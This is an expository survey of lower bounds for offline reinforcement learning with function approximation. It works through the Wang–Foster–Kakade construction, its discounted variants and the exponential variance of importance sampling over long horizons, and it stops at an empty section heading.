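# Statistical Hardness of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation, and Its Practical Relevance

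## Learning from a fixed dataset, and what counts as hard

Offline reinforcement learning tries to evaluate or improve a rule for making decisions using only a fixed set of past records. Reinforcement learning deals with sequences of decisions, where each choice affects later situations. Much of its success has come from programs that practice in a simulator for as long as the computing budget allows. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that patients, students and users of recommendation systems are hard to simulate, and that experiments on them can harm them. But hospitals and websites keep logs of what they did and what happened next, and offline methods use those logs.

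Logs record the consequences of decisions that somebody took. Judging a different decision rule requires extrapolating from them, and the theory is mostly about how many records that takes. In ordinary supervised learning, where a program learns to predict a label from examples, the number is modest if the family of predictors contains the right one and the examples are varied enough. Since 2020, researchers have proved in a series of theorems that sequential decisions can require far more records. The number may have to grow exponentially with the length of the sequence, or else grow with the number of possible situations.

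### States, policies and Q-functions

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Its return J(π) is the expected sum of rewards over an episode of H steps, where H is the horizon. Many papers instead let the process run forever and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Rewards much more than 1/(1−γ) steps away then count for little, so 1/(1−γ) is called the effective horizon. It is 100 steps when γ is 0.99.

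Suppose a clinic sees each patient three times. At each visit the patient is either unwell or well, and the doctor either treats or waits. An unwell patient is well at the next visit with probability 0.8 after treatment and 0.3 without it. Well patients stay well. A visit earns reward 1 if the patient is well and 0 otherwise, and every patient starts unwell. The policy "always treat" has expected return 0 + 0.8 + 0.96 = 1.76.

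The Q-function of a policy, Qₕ^π(s,a), is the expected reward from step h onward if one takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which expresses the value now through the value one step later:

Qₕ^π(s,a) = R(s,a) + E[ Qₕ₊₁^π(s′, π(s′)) ],

where s′ is the random next state. For "always treat" one can solve it backwards. At the last visit Q₃ is 1 for a well patient and 0 for an unwell one. At the second visit a well patient is worth 2 and an unwell patient on treatment 0.8. At the first visit, treating gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.76, the return again.

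In the discounted setting the right-hand side defines an operation on arbitrary functions, the Bellman operator:

(T^π f)(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[ f(s′, π(s′)) ].

Q^π is the fixed point of T^π, the only function that T^π leaves unchanged. Replacing f(s′, π(s′)) in T^π with the maximum of f(s′, a′) over actions a′ gives an operator T whose fixed point is Q⋆, the Q-function of the best policy.

### Two tasks and two ways to attack them

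Suppose the clinic's doctors have so far tossed a fair coin at each visit to decide whether to treat. The coin toss is the behavior policy. Offline policy evaluation means using their records to estimate the return of a different target policy, such as "always treat", to within a tolerance ε. Policy optimization means finding a policy whose return is within ε of the best. In principle, one could evaluate every policy and keep the best, but an MDP with |S| states and |A| actions has |A|^|S| deterministic policies, and a guarantee that covers all of them at once needs data in proportion to |S| log |A|.

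The most direct evaluation method is importance sampling, which reweights whole episodes by how much more likely they are under the target policy than under the behavior policy. One record in eight shows three treatments in a row. Those records get weight 8, the rest get weight 0, and the average is correct in expectation. With fifty visits instead of three, only one record in 2^50, or about one in 10^15, would get nonzero weight. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. They give the example of an MDP with a single state and two actions, where a moderate dataset is enough to evaluate any policy, but importance sampling still has exponentially large variance.

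The waste comes from ignoring the states. A record of an unwell patient who received treatment is informative about "always treat" whatever the doctor did the week before. Fitted Q-iteration exploits this by turning the Bellman equation into a chain of regressions. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, write the procedure out for a fixed horizon. For the clinic it comes to this:

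1. From the records of the last visit, fit a function q̂₃ that predicts the reward from the state and action.
2. For each second visit, compute the target r + q̂₃(s′, treat), where r is the reward on record and s′ the state the patient was in next. Fit q̂₂ to these targets.
3. Do the same for the first visit with q̂₂ in the target, and read off q̂₁(unwell, treat) as the estimate.

To optimize a policy instead of evaluating it, one replaces q̂(s′, treat) with the larger of q̂(s′, treat) and q̂(s′, wait). In the discounted setting, one runs the regression repeatedly on the same data, each time with targets computed from the previous round's estimate.

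With two states, "fit" can mean taking averages. If the state is a camera image or a full medical history, hardly any state appears twice, so the regression has to generalize. To make this possible, we first choose a function class F, which is a set of candidate Q-functions. A common choice is the linear class. A known map φ gives each state-action pair d numerical features, and each candidate has the form θ·φ(s,a) for some weight vector θ.

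### The supervised yardstick

With H = 1 there is no later step, and offline evaluation is plain regression of reward on state and action. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, measure the sequential problem against this case. Assume that the true expected reward is exactly linear, θ·φ(s,a), with feature vectors of length at most 1. Assume also feature coverage, a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the data's feature covariance matrix:

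σ_min( E_μ[ φ(s,a) φ(s,a)ᵀ ] ) ≥ λ,

where μ is the distribution of the data. A small eigenvalue would mean that some direction in feature space hardly occurs in the records. The best possible λ is 1/d, since the eigenvalues add up to at most 1.

Under these assumptions, least squares predicts well at every state and action, including ones far from the data. After n samples with noise variance σ², its error in θ has covariance of roughly σ²Λ⁻¹/n, where Λ is the covariance matrix above. The squared error of any prediction is therefore at most about σ²/(λn), which is σ²d/n at the best λ, 1/d. Wang and colleagues state the rate d/n for the squared error of the whole weight vector, but summing over the d coordinates at this λ gives d²/n. Either way, a modest multiple of d or d² samples is enough for any test distribution.

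So for one step, it is enough that the class contains the true function and the data cover the features. It seems natural to hope that the same conditions are enough over many steps, perhaps with a sample size polynomial in H.

### Conditions on the function class

Realizability requires Q^π ∈ F for the target policy π in policy evaluation, and Q⋆ ∈ F in policy optimization. All-policy realizability is a much stronger condition that requires Q^π ∈ F for every policy π.

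Fitted Q-iteration needs something else as well. Each of its regressions aims at T^π f, where f is the previous round's estimate, and f is in general not the true Q-function. If T^π f lies outside F, the regression has no right answer to find, even though Q^π itself is in the class. Bellman completeness rules this out:

T^π f ∈ F for every f ∈ F,

with T in place of T^π for optimization. It is an awkward condition. Anyone who doubts realizability can enlarge the class, and at worst this costs some extra data. Adding a function g to a complete class can destroy completeness, because T^π g has to be in the class too. Under completeness and good coverage, fitted Q-iteration does work, and much of the theory since has been about what happens without completeness.

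### Conditions on the data

For general function classes the usual measure of coverage is concentrability. Write dₕ^π(s,a) for the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h, and μₕ(s,a) for the frequency of that pair in the data. Concentrability with constant C means

dₕ^π(s,a) / μₕ(s,a) ≤ C for all h, s and a.

This condition is called partial coverage when it must hold for a single policy and full coverage when it must hold for every policy. In the clinic, the constant for "always treat" is about 2.9 and does not grow as visits are added, whereas the importance weights are 2^H. Full coverage requires a larger constant, which is 4.8 at three visits and grows by a factor of about 1.56 with each further visit. It grows because a policy of always waiting keeps many patients unwell for a long time, and the coin-tossing doctors see few such patients.

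Requiring a small C restricts the environment as much as the data. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to its own leaf and one leaf gives a slightly higher reward than the rest. With two actions and thirty steps, the tree has over a billion leaves, and no dataset can give every leaf a large enough share of the data to keep C small. They also describe an environment where C can be small, in which an agent moves between a few hidden locations and sees each one through an unlimited variety of images. Some data distribution there gives a C equal to the number of locations times the number of actions, regardless of the number of images.

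Feature coverage is weaker than concentrability. It can hold even when the target policy visits only states that never occur in the data, as long as the feature vectors of those states are combinations of feature vectors that do occur. This lack of overlap in states is harmless in one-step regression but matters a great deal over many steps.

How the records came about matters too. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three formats:

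- General data consist of separate transitions (s, a, r, s′) whose state and action come from any distribution at all, including states that no policy could reach.
- Admissible data are also separate transitions, but their states and actions occur with the frequencies that some actual policy produces.
- Trajectory data are complete episodes from a behavior policy.

In the clinic, trajectory data are full patient files, and admissible data are the same files cut into single visits and shuffled. Trajectories are at least as informative, because the full files can always be turned into shuffled visits but can't be recovered from them. A lower bound for trajectory data is therefore more troubling than one for admissible data.

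Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define an algorithm as sample-efficient if it finds an ε-optimal policy from a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε, the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), the concentrability constant C and log |F|. The log |F| term arises as it does in supervised learning. The chance that a single candidate looks misleadingly good falls exponentially with the sample size, so guarding against |F| candidates at once increases the required sample size by a factor of log |F|. For linear classes, the dimension d replaces log |F|. The number of samples must not depend on the number of states, because function approximation is meant to avoid that dependence.

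### How to prove that no algorithm will do

Most hardness proofs in this field use a pair of environments, or two groups of them. Suppose the target policy has return 0 in environment A and return 1 in environment B. An estimate with error below 1/2 would reveal which of the two produced the data. If n samples are not enough to tell A from B, no evaluation method can reliably achieve this accuracy with n samples, however much computing power it has. This is an information-theoretic lower bound. Both environments must satisfy all the assumptions, with the same function class and coverage guarantee, because otherwise the failure could be due to a violated assumption.

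Jia and colleagues use a simple example to explain why concentrability matters when there are few states. Let x be the state with the largest ratio, C, of how often the target policy visits it to how often it appears in the data, and suppose the target policy reaches x with probability at least ε. In environment A every action in x earns +1, in environment B every action in x earns −1, and all other rewards are 0. Only records from x can distinguish A from B, and on average the first one appears after at least C samples.

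In other constructions, every sample carries a little information about which environment produced the data. Suppose the data contain n independent tosses of a coin that is fair in A and comes up heads with probability (1+ε)/2 in B. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is about ε²/2 for one toss and nε²/2 for all n. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event determined by the tosses then differs between A and B by at most about ε√n/2. A test that is right with probability 0.9 in both environments must answer "B" with probability 0.9 in B and 0.1 in A, a difference of 0.8. So n must be at least about 2.56/ε², which is about 25,600 tosses when ε is 0.01.

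Detecting a bias a thousand times smaller takes a million times as many tosses. The hard part of proving a lower bound is making the bias tiny while keeping the returns a full unit apart. A long horizon allows this, and in the proof by Wang and colleagues the bias shrinks exponentially with the horizon H.

### Older examples, in which one algorithm fails

Much older warnings about Q-functions and function approximation were of a different kind. Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, gave an example in which all rewards are zero and the linear class contains the correct all-zero answer, yet the weights of a standard incremental method grow without limit. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, gave an even smaller example. In its simplest form, it has two states and no choice of action. The first state leads to the second, the second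 leads back to itself, and every reward is zero. The class has one weight w and assigns value w to the first state and 2w to the second, so w = 0 is exactly right.

Run fitted Q-iteration on equal numbers of transitions from both states. If the current weight is wₖ, the regression target is 2γwₖ in both cases, and the next weight minimizes

(w − 2γwₖ)² + (2w − 2γwₖ)².

The solution is wₖ₊₁ = (6γ/5)wₖ, so the weight grows every round when γ is above 5/6. At γ = 0.95 the factor is 1.14, and a starting weight of 1 reaches almost half a million after a hundred rounds. This happens even with unlimited data, exact minimization and a realizable class, because the class is not complete. One Bellman step turns the values (w, 2w) into two equal numbers, and the only function in the class with two equal values is zero.

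The mix of data also matters. A long run of this process spends nearly all its time in the second state, and regression on such data gives wₖ₊₁ ≈ γwₖ, so wₖ shrinks to zero. In *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved more generally that, with linear functions, an incremental method related to fitted Q-iteration converges if states occur in the data as often as the process visits them.

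Sutton and Barto's textbook uses the term "deadly triad" for the dangerous combination of function approximation, bootstrapping (regression on targets that contain one's own estimates) and off-policy learning (data from a policy other than the target). The name is a little too strong, since several algorithms combine all three successfully, as van Hasselt, Doron and Strub (2018) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*. In course slides at the University of Wisconsin, Hanna treats each ingredient as a matter of degree, since one can bootstrap less by using several real rewards before the estimate, or generalize less crudely with a larger network. Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2023) propose a stable variant of Q-learning in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning*.

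Divergence is a property of an algorithm, so one algorithm's divergence doesn't prove that another, perhaps not yet invented, would also fail. In the two-state example, the same data give the right answer if we directly minimize the Bellman error, the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation with the same w on both. The sum of squared gaps, (w − 2γw)² + (2w − 2γw)², is smallest at w = 0. This method doesn't work in general. When transitions are random, the squared gap on the data overstates the true Bellman error by a variance term, and minimizing it unfairly penalizes functions whose values differ a lot among the possible next states. Baird's remedy was to draw two independent next states from the same state and action, which requires a simulator.

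### The conjecture of Chen and Jiang

Chen and Jiang observed that every known guarantee for fitted Q-iteration and its relatives assumed completeness or something similar on top of realizability. They conjectured that sample-efficient optimization is impossible for any algorithm under realizability and full-coverage concentrability alone. Their formal statement is limited to algorithms that access a state s only through its value profile, the list of numbers f(s,a) for all candidates f in F and all actions a.

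Chen and Jiang could not prove this, and they explained why the usual approaches fail. Lower bounds in statistics often start from an exponentially large family of environments. But a learner who knows the family M can search it for the environment that fits the data, and Chen and Jiang showed that data of order C log |M|, times polynomial factors in the horizon and the accuracy, is enough for this search. If M is exponentially large, log |M| is only polynomial, so the problem is not hard. Small state spaces fail too, even with the value-profile restriction, because a learner can merge all states that have the same profile. Realizability guarantees that merged states have the same Q⋆, and the best policy for the merged model is then a good policy for the original, with the data needed polynomial in the number of states. A hard example would therefore need very many states and a very large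 family of environments. Chen and Jiang added that even a proof would not show that completeness is necessary, since some other extra condition might work as well.

Xie and Jiang's *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020) cast doubt on the conjecture with an algorithm that doesn't need completeness, though it needs a stricter form of concentrability. Xie and Jiang wrote that the picture had become much less clear. Wang and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem the same year, but it assumes feature coverage, which is too weak a condition to resolve the conjecture. Foster and colleagues proved the conjecture in 2021.

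## Proofs with well-spread features: errors that multiply at each step

In a one-step problem, realizability and feature coverage keep the sample size modest. Wang and colleagues proved that these two conditions are not enough over many steps. Their theorem assumes that the Q-function of every policy is linear in d known features, and that the data's feature covariance matrix has smallest eigenvalue 1/d at every step, the highest possible value. Even so, for every algorithm there is an MDP satisfying these assumptions in which it needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's return to within a constant error with probability 0.9. This holds for any policy the algorithm has to evaluate.

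The proof is short. It uses two actions, deterministic transitions and only about dH/2 states, whereas lower bounds in reinforcement learning typically need a number of states exponential in the horizon.

### The construction

Each step, or level, has m = d/2 ordinary states, numbered 1 to m, and one extra state called the sum state. Action a₁ leads from any state to the next level's sum state. Action a₂ does the same from the sum state, but from an ordinary state it leads to the ordinary state with the same number at the next level. Episodes start in the sum state of level 1, so every policy passes through the same H sum states, and all policies have the same return.

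Let eᵢ be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Ordinary state c has feature vector e_c for action a₁ and e_{m+c} for action a₂. For both actions, the sum state has feature vector (e₁ + … + e_m)/√m, which also has length 1.

The proof depends on this last vector. Suppose a₁ has value v in every ordinary state of some level. A linear function must then give the sum state the value m·v/√m = √m·v, which is √m times the value of each state whose features it combines.

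The records at each level include the m ordinary states and both actions with equal probability, and never include the sum states. The feature vectors of these state-action pairs are the d unit vectors, so the covariance matrix is the identity divided by d, and every eigenvalue is 1/d.

The rewards depend on one unknown number r₀. At the last level, an ordinary state gives a reward of +1 with probability (1+r₀)/2 and −1 otherwise, so its expected reward is r₀. Ordinary states at earlier levels give zero reward. The sum states give a deterministic reward of r₀√m at the last level and r₀(√m − 1)m^((H−h)/2) at each earlier level h.

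These rewards make every Q-function linear, which can be checked by working backwards from the last level. At that level, an ordinary state has value r₀ and the sum state has value √m·r₀, as the features require. One level earlier, a₁ in an ordinary state gives no reward and leads to the sum state, so its value is √m·r₀. The sum state at that level gives a reward of (m − √m)r₀ and leads to a state with value √m·r₀, so its value is m·r₀, again √m times the value of a₁ in an ordinary state. The pattern repeats up to level 1, where the sum state has value m^(H/2)·r₀. The value of a₂ in an ordinary state depends on the policy, but each of these state-action pairs has its own feature coordinate, so a linear function can match any value.

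Take d = 8 and H = 10. Then m is 4, √m is 2, and there are 50 states. Let r₀ be 0 in environment A and 1/1024 in environment B. In A, every state is worth zero. In B, the values double with each level toward the start:

| Level | Value of a₁ in an ordinary state | Reward in the sum state | Value of the sum state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 9 | 1/512 | 1/512 | 1/256 |
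| 10 | 1/1024 | 1/512 | 1/512 |

So the return of any policy is 0 in environment A and 1 in environment B.

### Telling the two environments apart

Environments A and B have the same states, transitions, features and data distribution. Records from the first nine levels can't distinguish them, because the reward is always zero and the learner could have predicted the next state. Only the rewards at the last level differ. In A they are tosses of a fair coin, and in B the coin comes up +1 with probability (1 + 1/1024)/2.

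An estimate of the return with error below 1/2 is enough to tell which coin it is. Naming the right coin with probability 0.9 takes at least about 2.56 × 1024² tosses, or 2.7 million records from the last level. In general the number is of order m^H, here 4^10. Each additional level multiplies it by four, so at H = 20 it is on the order of a trillion. In a one-step problem with the same eight features and the same noise, 800 records are enough to predict the value of any state with a standard error of at most 0.1.

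Knowing the construction doesn't help the learner. The search through known environments that Chen and Jiang described needs data in proportion to the concentrability constant C, which is infinite here because every policy visits sum states and the data contain none. A single record from the first sum state would identify the environment, since the reward there is 1/2 in environment B and 0 in environment A.

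Wang and colleagues note that the construction also works if the feature vectors are nearly orthogonal instead of unit vectors along the axes, and if the sum state weights them unequally, as long as the weights have a large enough total. The error grows only if there are at least four features, since the factor √m is 1 when d = 2.

### How least squares multiplies its own errors

The lower bound applies to every algorithm. To see where the difficulty arises in an actual calculation, Wang and colleagues analyzed least-squares policy evaluation, which is fitted Q-iteration with a linear function class and a fixed target policy. This method fits a weight vector θ̂ₕ at each level h.

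Let θₕ be the true weights, and let Φₕ be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the records at level h. Let Φ̄ₕ₊₁ be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors that come next, when the target policy chooses the action in the recorded next state. The procedure also adds a small multiple λ of the identity to keep the regression stable, so that Λ̂ₕ = ΦₕᵀΦₕ + λI. The errors then satisfy

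θ̂ₕ − θₕ = uₕ + Mₕ(θ̂ₕ₊₁ − θₕ₊₁), where Mₕ = Λ̂ₕ⁻¹ΦₕᵀΦ̄ₕ₊₁.

The term uₕ = Λ̂ₕ⁻¹(Φₕᵀξₕ − λθₕ) is the new error made at level h. It consists of the noise ξₕ in the observed rewards and next states, plus a slight pull toward zero from λ. Substituting the equation into itself gives the total error at level 1:

θ̂₁ − θ₁ = u₁ + M₁u₂ + M₁M₂u₃ + … + M₁M₂⋯M_{H−1}u_H.

The error in the estimated return exactly equals the inner product of this vector with the feature vector of the starting state and action. Noise from the last level is multiplied by H − 1 matrices before it reaches the estimate. If each matrix stretches the noise by a constant factor, the error is exponential in H.

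How far can they stretch it? Let Λₕ be the covariance matrix of the features in the data at level h. Let Λ̄ₕ be the covariance matrix of the features that the target policy meets at level h after one step from a record at level h − 1. Wang and colleagues define the shift factor Cₕ as a number of at least 1 for which

xᵀΛ̄ₕx ≤ Cₕ · xᵀΛₕx for every vector x.

Now put the weight error θ̂ₕ − θₕ in the place of x. Then xᵀΛₕx is the mean squared prediction error on the data at level h, and xᵀΛ̄ₕx is the mean squared error in the targets for level h − 1. A least-squares fit does not enlarge the error in its targets, so the squared error grows by at most a factor Cₕ from one level to the next. Over all levels the factors multiply. With N records per level, the bound on the squared error of the estimated return is, apart from constants and logarithms,

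C₁C₂⋯C_H · d^(3/2) H⁵ / √N.

In the example with d = 8, one possible target policy always chooses a₂. Half the records at each level lead to the next sum state, so the direction of the sum state's feature vector has weight 1/2 in Λ̄ₕ but only 1/8 in Λₕ, and Cₕ is 4. The factor is 8 at level 1 because the target policy always starts in the sum state. The product of the factors is 8 × 4⁹, about 2.1 million.

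The actual error on this example is just as bad. Without the λ term, the estimated value of the last sum state has variance of about 8/N, and each earlier level exactly doubles the error, so the estimated return has variance 8 × 4⁹/N. The estimate is unbiased, but with 100,000 records at each level, or a million in all, its standard error is about 4.6, while the true value is either 0 or 1. Someone who knew the construction could instead average all the last-level rewards and multiply by 1024, but this would only halve the variance.

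Bellman completeness fails here. Suppose the current estimate for the next sum state is v. One Bellman step gives a₁ the value v in each ordinary state, so a linear function that fits these values must give the sum state 2v. But the Bellman step gives the sum state its reward plus v. The two agree only when v equals that reward, which is the true value. The fitted function doubles any error in v, while the Bellman step counts it only once. Wang and colleagues point out that if completeness is also assumed, feature coverage is enough for a polynomial sample size.

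### Choosing a policy, and a version with random transitions

Finding a good policy can take as many samples as estimating returns. Adding a new starting state to the MDP shows this. One action there gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode, and the other leads into the original construction. Taking the 0.5 is best in environment A, entering the construction is best in environment B, and the wrong choice lowers the return by 0.5 in both. To choose reliably, the learner has to know which environment it is in, which takes as many samples as before.

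Under the same assumptions, a polynomial number of samples is enough if the learner can interact with the environment, running its current policy and using the observed returns as regression targets. These targets do not contain earlier estimates, so errors do not build up from level to level.

The main construction has random rewards and fixed transitions, but Wang and colleagues also built one with fixed rewards and random transitions. All rewards are zero until the last level, where one state gives a reward of +1 and another gives −1. In the sum state, the target policy takes an action that leads toward the +1 with probability slightly above 1/2, and the excess over 1/2 grows by a constant factor with each level closer to the start. The data include the sum state, but never with that action. They do include some transitions at the second-to-last level with a tiny excess r₀, so the learner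 again has to tell a nearly fair coin from a fair one. The proof gives a bound of order (d/2 − 1)^(H−2), though the theorem states only the exponent H/2. Errors in estimated transition probabilities can therefore multiply just as errors in estimated rewards do.

One objection to the first construction is that no policy could have produced its data, because half the records at one level lead to a sum state, yet no record at the next level starts there. The second construction avoids this problem by using data from a single behavior policy. In exchange, its assumption on the function class is weaker, because only the target policy's Q-function is linear. The result also can't hold for every target policy, because one can always evaluate the behavior policy from its own records.

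### Discounted rewards: when infinite data are not enough

Results for a horizon H usually carry over to a discount factor γ, with 1/(1−γ) replacing H, but here the discounted problem is harder. Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020) show this in *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* with only two states, one feature and no choice of action. State x gives no reward and leads to state y, which gives reward r at every step and leads back to itself. The feature is γ for x and 1 for y.

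The value of y is r/(1−γ) and the value of x is γ times that, so the class contains the true values for any r. All the data come from x. The covariance matrix is the single number γ², which is 0.98 for γ = 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. But each record contains only a reward of zero and a move to y, so even infinitely many records give no information about r. If rewards can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the value of x can lie anywhere between 0 and 99.

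The Bellman equation at x, with unknown weight θ, is γθ = 0 + γθ, which holds for every θ. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) describes the general effect. In ordinary regression, a record measures the unknown weights along the direction φ(s,a). In reinforcement learning, the observed reward measures them along φ(s,a) − γφ(s′,π(s′)), the present features minus the discounted next ones. Even when the vectors φ(s,a) are perfectly spread out, some of these differences can be zero, as the only one is in the two-state example. Zanette calls this the bootstrapping problem and distinguishes it from the extrapolation problem in the finite-horizon proof, where a small statistical error grows.

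A finite-horizon problem with good feature coverage at every level can't fail in this way. At the last level the rewards are the values, so enough data determine θ_H, which then determines θ_{H−1}, and so on back to the first level. The two-state example also stops working if it is cut off after H steps. At the last step x would be worth 0 and y would be worth r, and no multiple of the features γ and 1 matches both unless r is zero. Amortila and colleagues left open whether this difference between the two settings is fundamental.

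They extended the example to d features by placing d copies side by side, with one feature for each copy, which makes the covariance matrix γ²/d times the identity. To extend it to choosing a policy, they gave x a second action leading to a third state that pays r′ forever. The data don't show which of r and r′ is larger, so no learner can choose well.

The smallest eigenvalue in these examples, γ²/d, falls a little short of the best possible 1/d. The shortfall turns out to matter. Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett (2021), in *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, constructed a hard problem with smallest eigenvalue q/d for every q between γ² and 1. The number of samples needed for error ε is at least of order

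d / (γ²(q − γ²)ε²)

times a factor exponential in dγ². At q = γ² this is infinite, which is the result of Amortila and colleagues. At q = 1, with the best possible coverage, it is finite but still exponential in the number of features.

Their construction stacks levels of ordinary states and sum states much as Wang and colleagues did, and gives each ordinary state a predecessor that plays the role of x. When q = γ², all the data come from predecessors. When q is larger, some records come from the ordinary states, including those at the bottom level, where the informative rewards are. A discounted problem has one weight vector for all states, so each level needs its own block of features, and the exponent is therefore in d rather than H. In the finite-horizon example, each level had its own weights, so all ten levels could use the same eight features. With γ = 0.99 and four ordinary states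 per level, the squared error grows by a factor of 3.92 per level. Ten levels require 40 features and multiply the squared error by about 860,000.

Chen and colleagues also found a condition under which least-squares policy evaluation avoids this error growth. In the discounted setting, every round multiplies the error by the same matrix, and a polynomial number of samples is enough if the shift factor for one step is below 1/γ². At γ = 0.99 that limit is 1.02, so the condition allows very little shift.

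### Whether feature coverage is the right condition

These examples are all small and would be easy with different data. In the example with 50 states, if the records at level 1 came evenly from all five states, the sum state would appear after five records on average, and its reward would reveal the answer. Zanette made this objection to both results from 2020, pointing out that the hard problems have so few states and actions that a uniform distribution over all of them solves the evaluation problem. On this reading, the proofs show that a condition on the covariance matrix is too weak, but leave open whether well-chosen data would be enough. Foster and colleagues similarly concluded that feature coverage "may not be the right assumption for offline RL", and traced the failures to under-coverage, meaning that the data miss states that matter. Concentrability excludes the two-state example,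 because with finitely many states and actions it guarantees that infinite data determine the answer.

The objection is sound, and the finite-horizon example is even more fragile than the objection suggests. If 1% of the records at each level came from the sum state, the smallest eigenvalue would fall only from 1/d to 0.99/d, and about a hundred records would be enough. The smallest eigenvalue can equal 1/d only if the data exclude the sum state, because any record from it makes the covariance matrix uneven. An analyst who followed the usual rule for regression and spread the feature vectors as evenly as possible would therefore leave out the one state that matters. Zanette notes that in discounted problems this classical design can make learning impossible even with infinite data.

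The theorems support a practical warning that is narrower than their headline. A well-conditioned feature covariance matrix justifies predictions far from the data in ordinary regression, but the proofs show that it doesn't justify trusting a long chain of regressions. One can easily compute this matrix from a log, while concentrability is much harder to check because it depends on which states untried policies would visit. Whether the shift factors in real datasets are anywhere near 4 per step has to be measured.

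Zheng (2026) narrows the warning further in *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability*, which keeps the assumption that every policy's Q-function is linear but takes the data to be complete trajectories from one behavior policy. The coverage condition again concerns feature covariances, and requires every policy's feature covariance matrix to be at most C times that of the data. This holds with C = d if feature vectors have length at most 1 and the data's covariance matrix has smallest eigenvalue 1/d. The number of trajectories needed for an ε-optimal policy is then of order d³H⁵/ε², up to logarithms. The setting of Wang and colleagues' main theorem is therefore hard only because its data are separate transitions from an arbitrary distribution. Their second construction takes its data from a policy, but keeps linearity only for the target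 policy.

For discounted problems, Zanette proved that choosing better data does not always make offline learning with linear Q-functions efficient. Even the best data distribution that one can fix in advance may require a dataset whose size is exponential in d.

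## Proofs about data collected in advance or logged by a policy

The proof by Wang and colleagues relies on a dataset that leaves out the one state that matters. Other proofs cover the best dataset anyone could choose in advance, or logs collected by following a policy. Importance sampling, which makes the fewest assumptions of any evaluation method, shows the difficulty with logs most clearly.

### Importance sampling over many steps

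For a behavior policy b and a target policy π, the weight of a logged episode is

ρ = π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) × … × π(a_H|s_H)/b(a_H|s_H).

The estimated return is the average of ρG over the logged episodes, where G is an episode's total reward. Transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel in ρ, so the method needs neither a Q-function nor a model of the environment.

To see how fast the variance grows, suppose both policies ignore the state, so that the H ratios are independent. Each ratio has mean 1, and its square has mean

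M = Σₐ π(a)²/b(a),

which is above 1 unless the policies are identical. Means of independent factors multiply, so the weight ρ has variance M^H − 1.

Suppose there are two actions and the behavior policy picks each with probability 0.5. If the target policy picks action 1 with probability 0.9, each ratio is 1.8 or 0.2, and M is (1.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 1.64. The table gives the number of episodes needed for a standard error of 0.1 when every episode returns 1.

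| Target's probability of action 1 | M | Episodes at H = 10 | Episodes at H = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 48 | 611 |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | 14,000 | 5.5 × 10¹² |
| 1 | 2 | 102,300 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |

The estimate stays usable over fairly long horizons only if the policies differ slightly. In the middle row at H = 50, a typical episode has 25 ratios of each kind and a weight of 0.6^50, or about 10⁻¹¹, although the average weight is 1. That average comes mostly from episodes that resemble the target's own, with action 1 chosen at least 45 times, and only about two in a billion logged episodes are like that. An analyst with a log of realistic size would see an estimate close to zero and little sign that anything was wrong.

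Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) prove in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that this is the general pattern. If the behavior policy keeps revisiting the whole state space and the ratios are bounded, the weight shrinks like e^(−cH), where c is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action choices. The variance grows at least exponentially in H, at a rate that increases with c.

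One remedy is to weight each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions can't affect it. Liu and colleagues show that this makes the variance polynomial if γ times the largest ratio is at most 1, which at γ = 0.99 means that no ratio can exceed about 1.01. A stronger remedy, from *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018), replaces the product of ratios with the single ratio of visit frequencies that concentrability bounds. If these ratios are bounded and known, the variance grows only like H². In practice they have to be estimated, and on short horizons even the exact ratios can increase the variance. In a two-step example from Liu and colleagues, plain importance sampling has variance 0.23 and the state-based version has 0.32.

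Reweighting the logged episodes does not help in an example from Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*. Action 1 moves along a chain of H states, action 2 moves permanently to a second chain, and the only reward is 1 for taking action 1 at the end of the main chain. The behavior policy chooses between the actions with equal probability, and the target policy always takes action 1. On average, one episode in 2^H gets weight 2^H and the rest get zero, so with n episodes the variance is (2^H − 1)/n. At H = 20, a standard error of 0.1 requires about 105 million episodes. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n, a common way to reduce variance, gives an estimate of 0 until the first all-1 episode appears, which also takes on the order of 2^H episodes.

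The state-based ratio at the end of the chain is also 2^H. Every method fails here if the final reward is unknown, because only an all-1 episode reveals it. A learner that could sample the last state directly would need only one record.

### The best dataset chosen in advance

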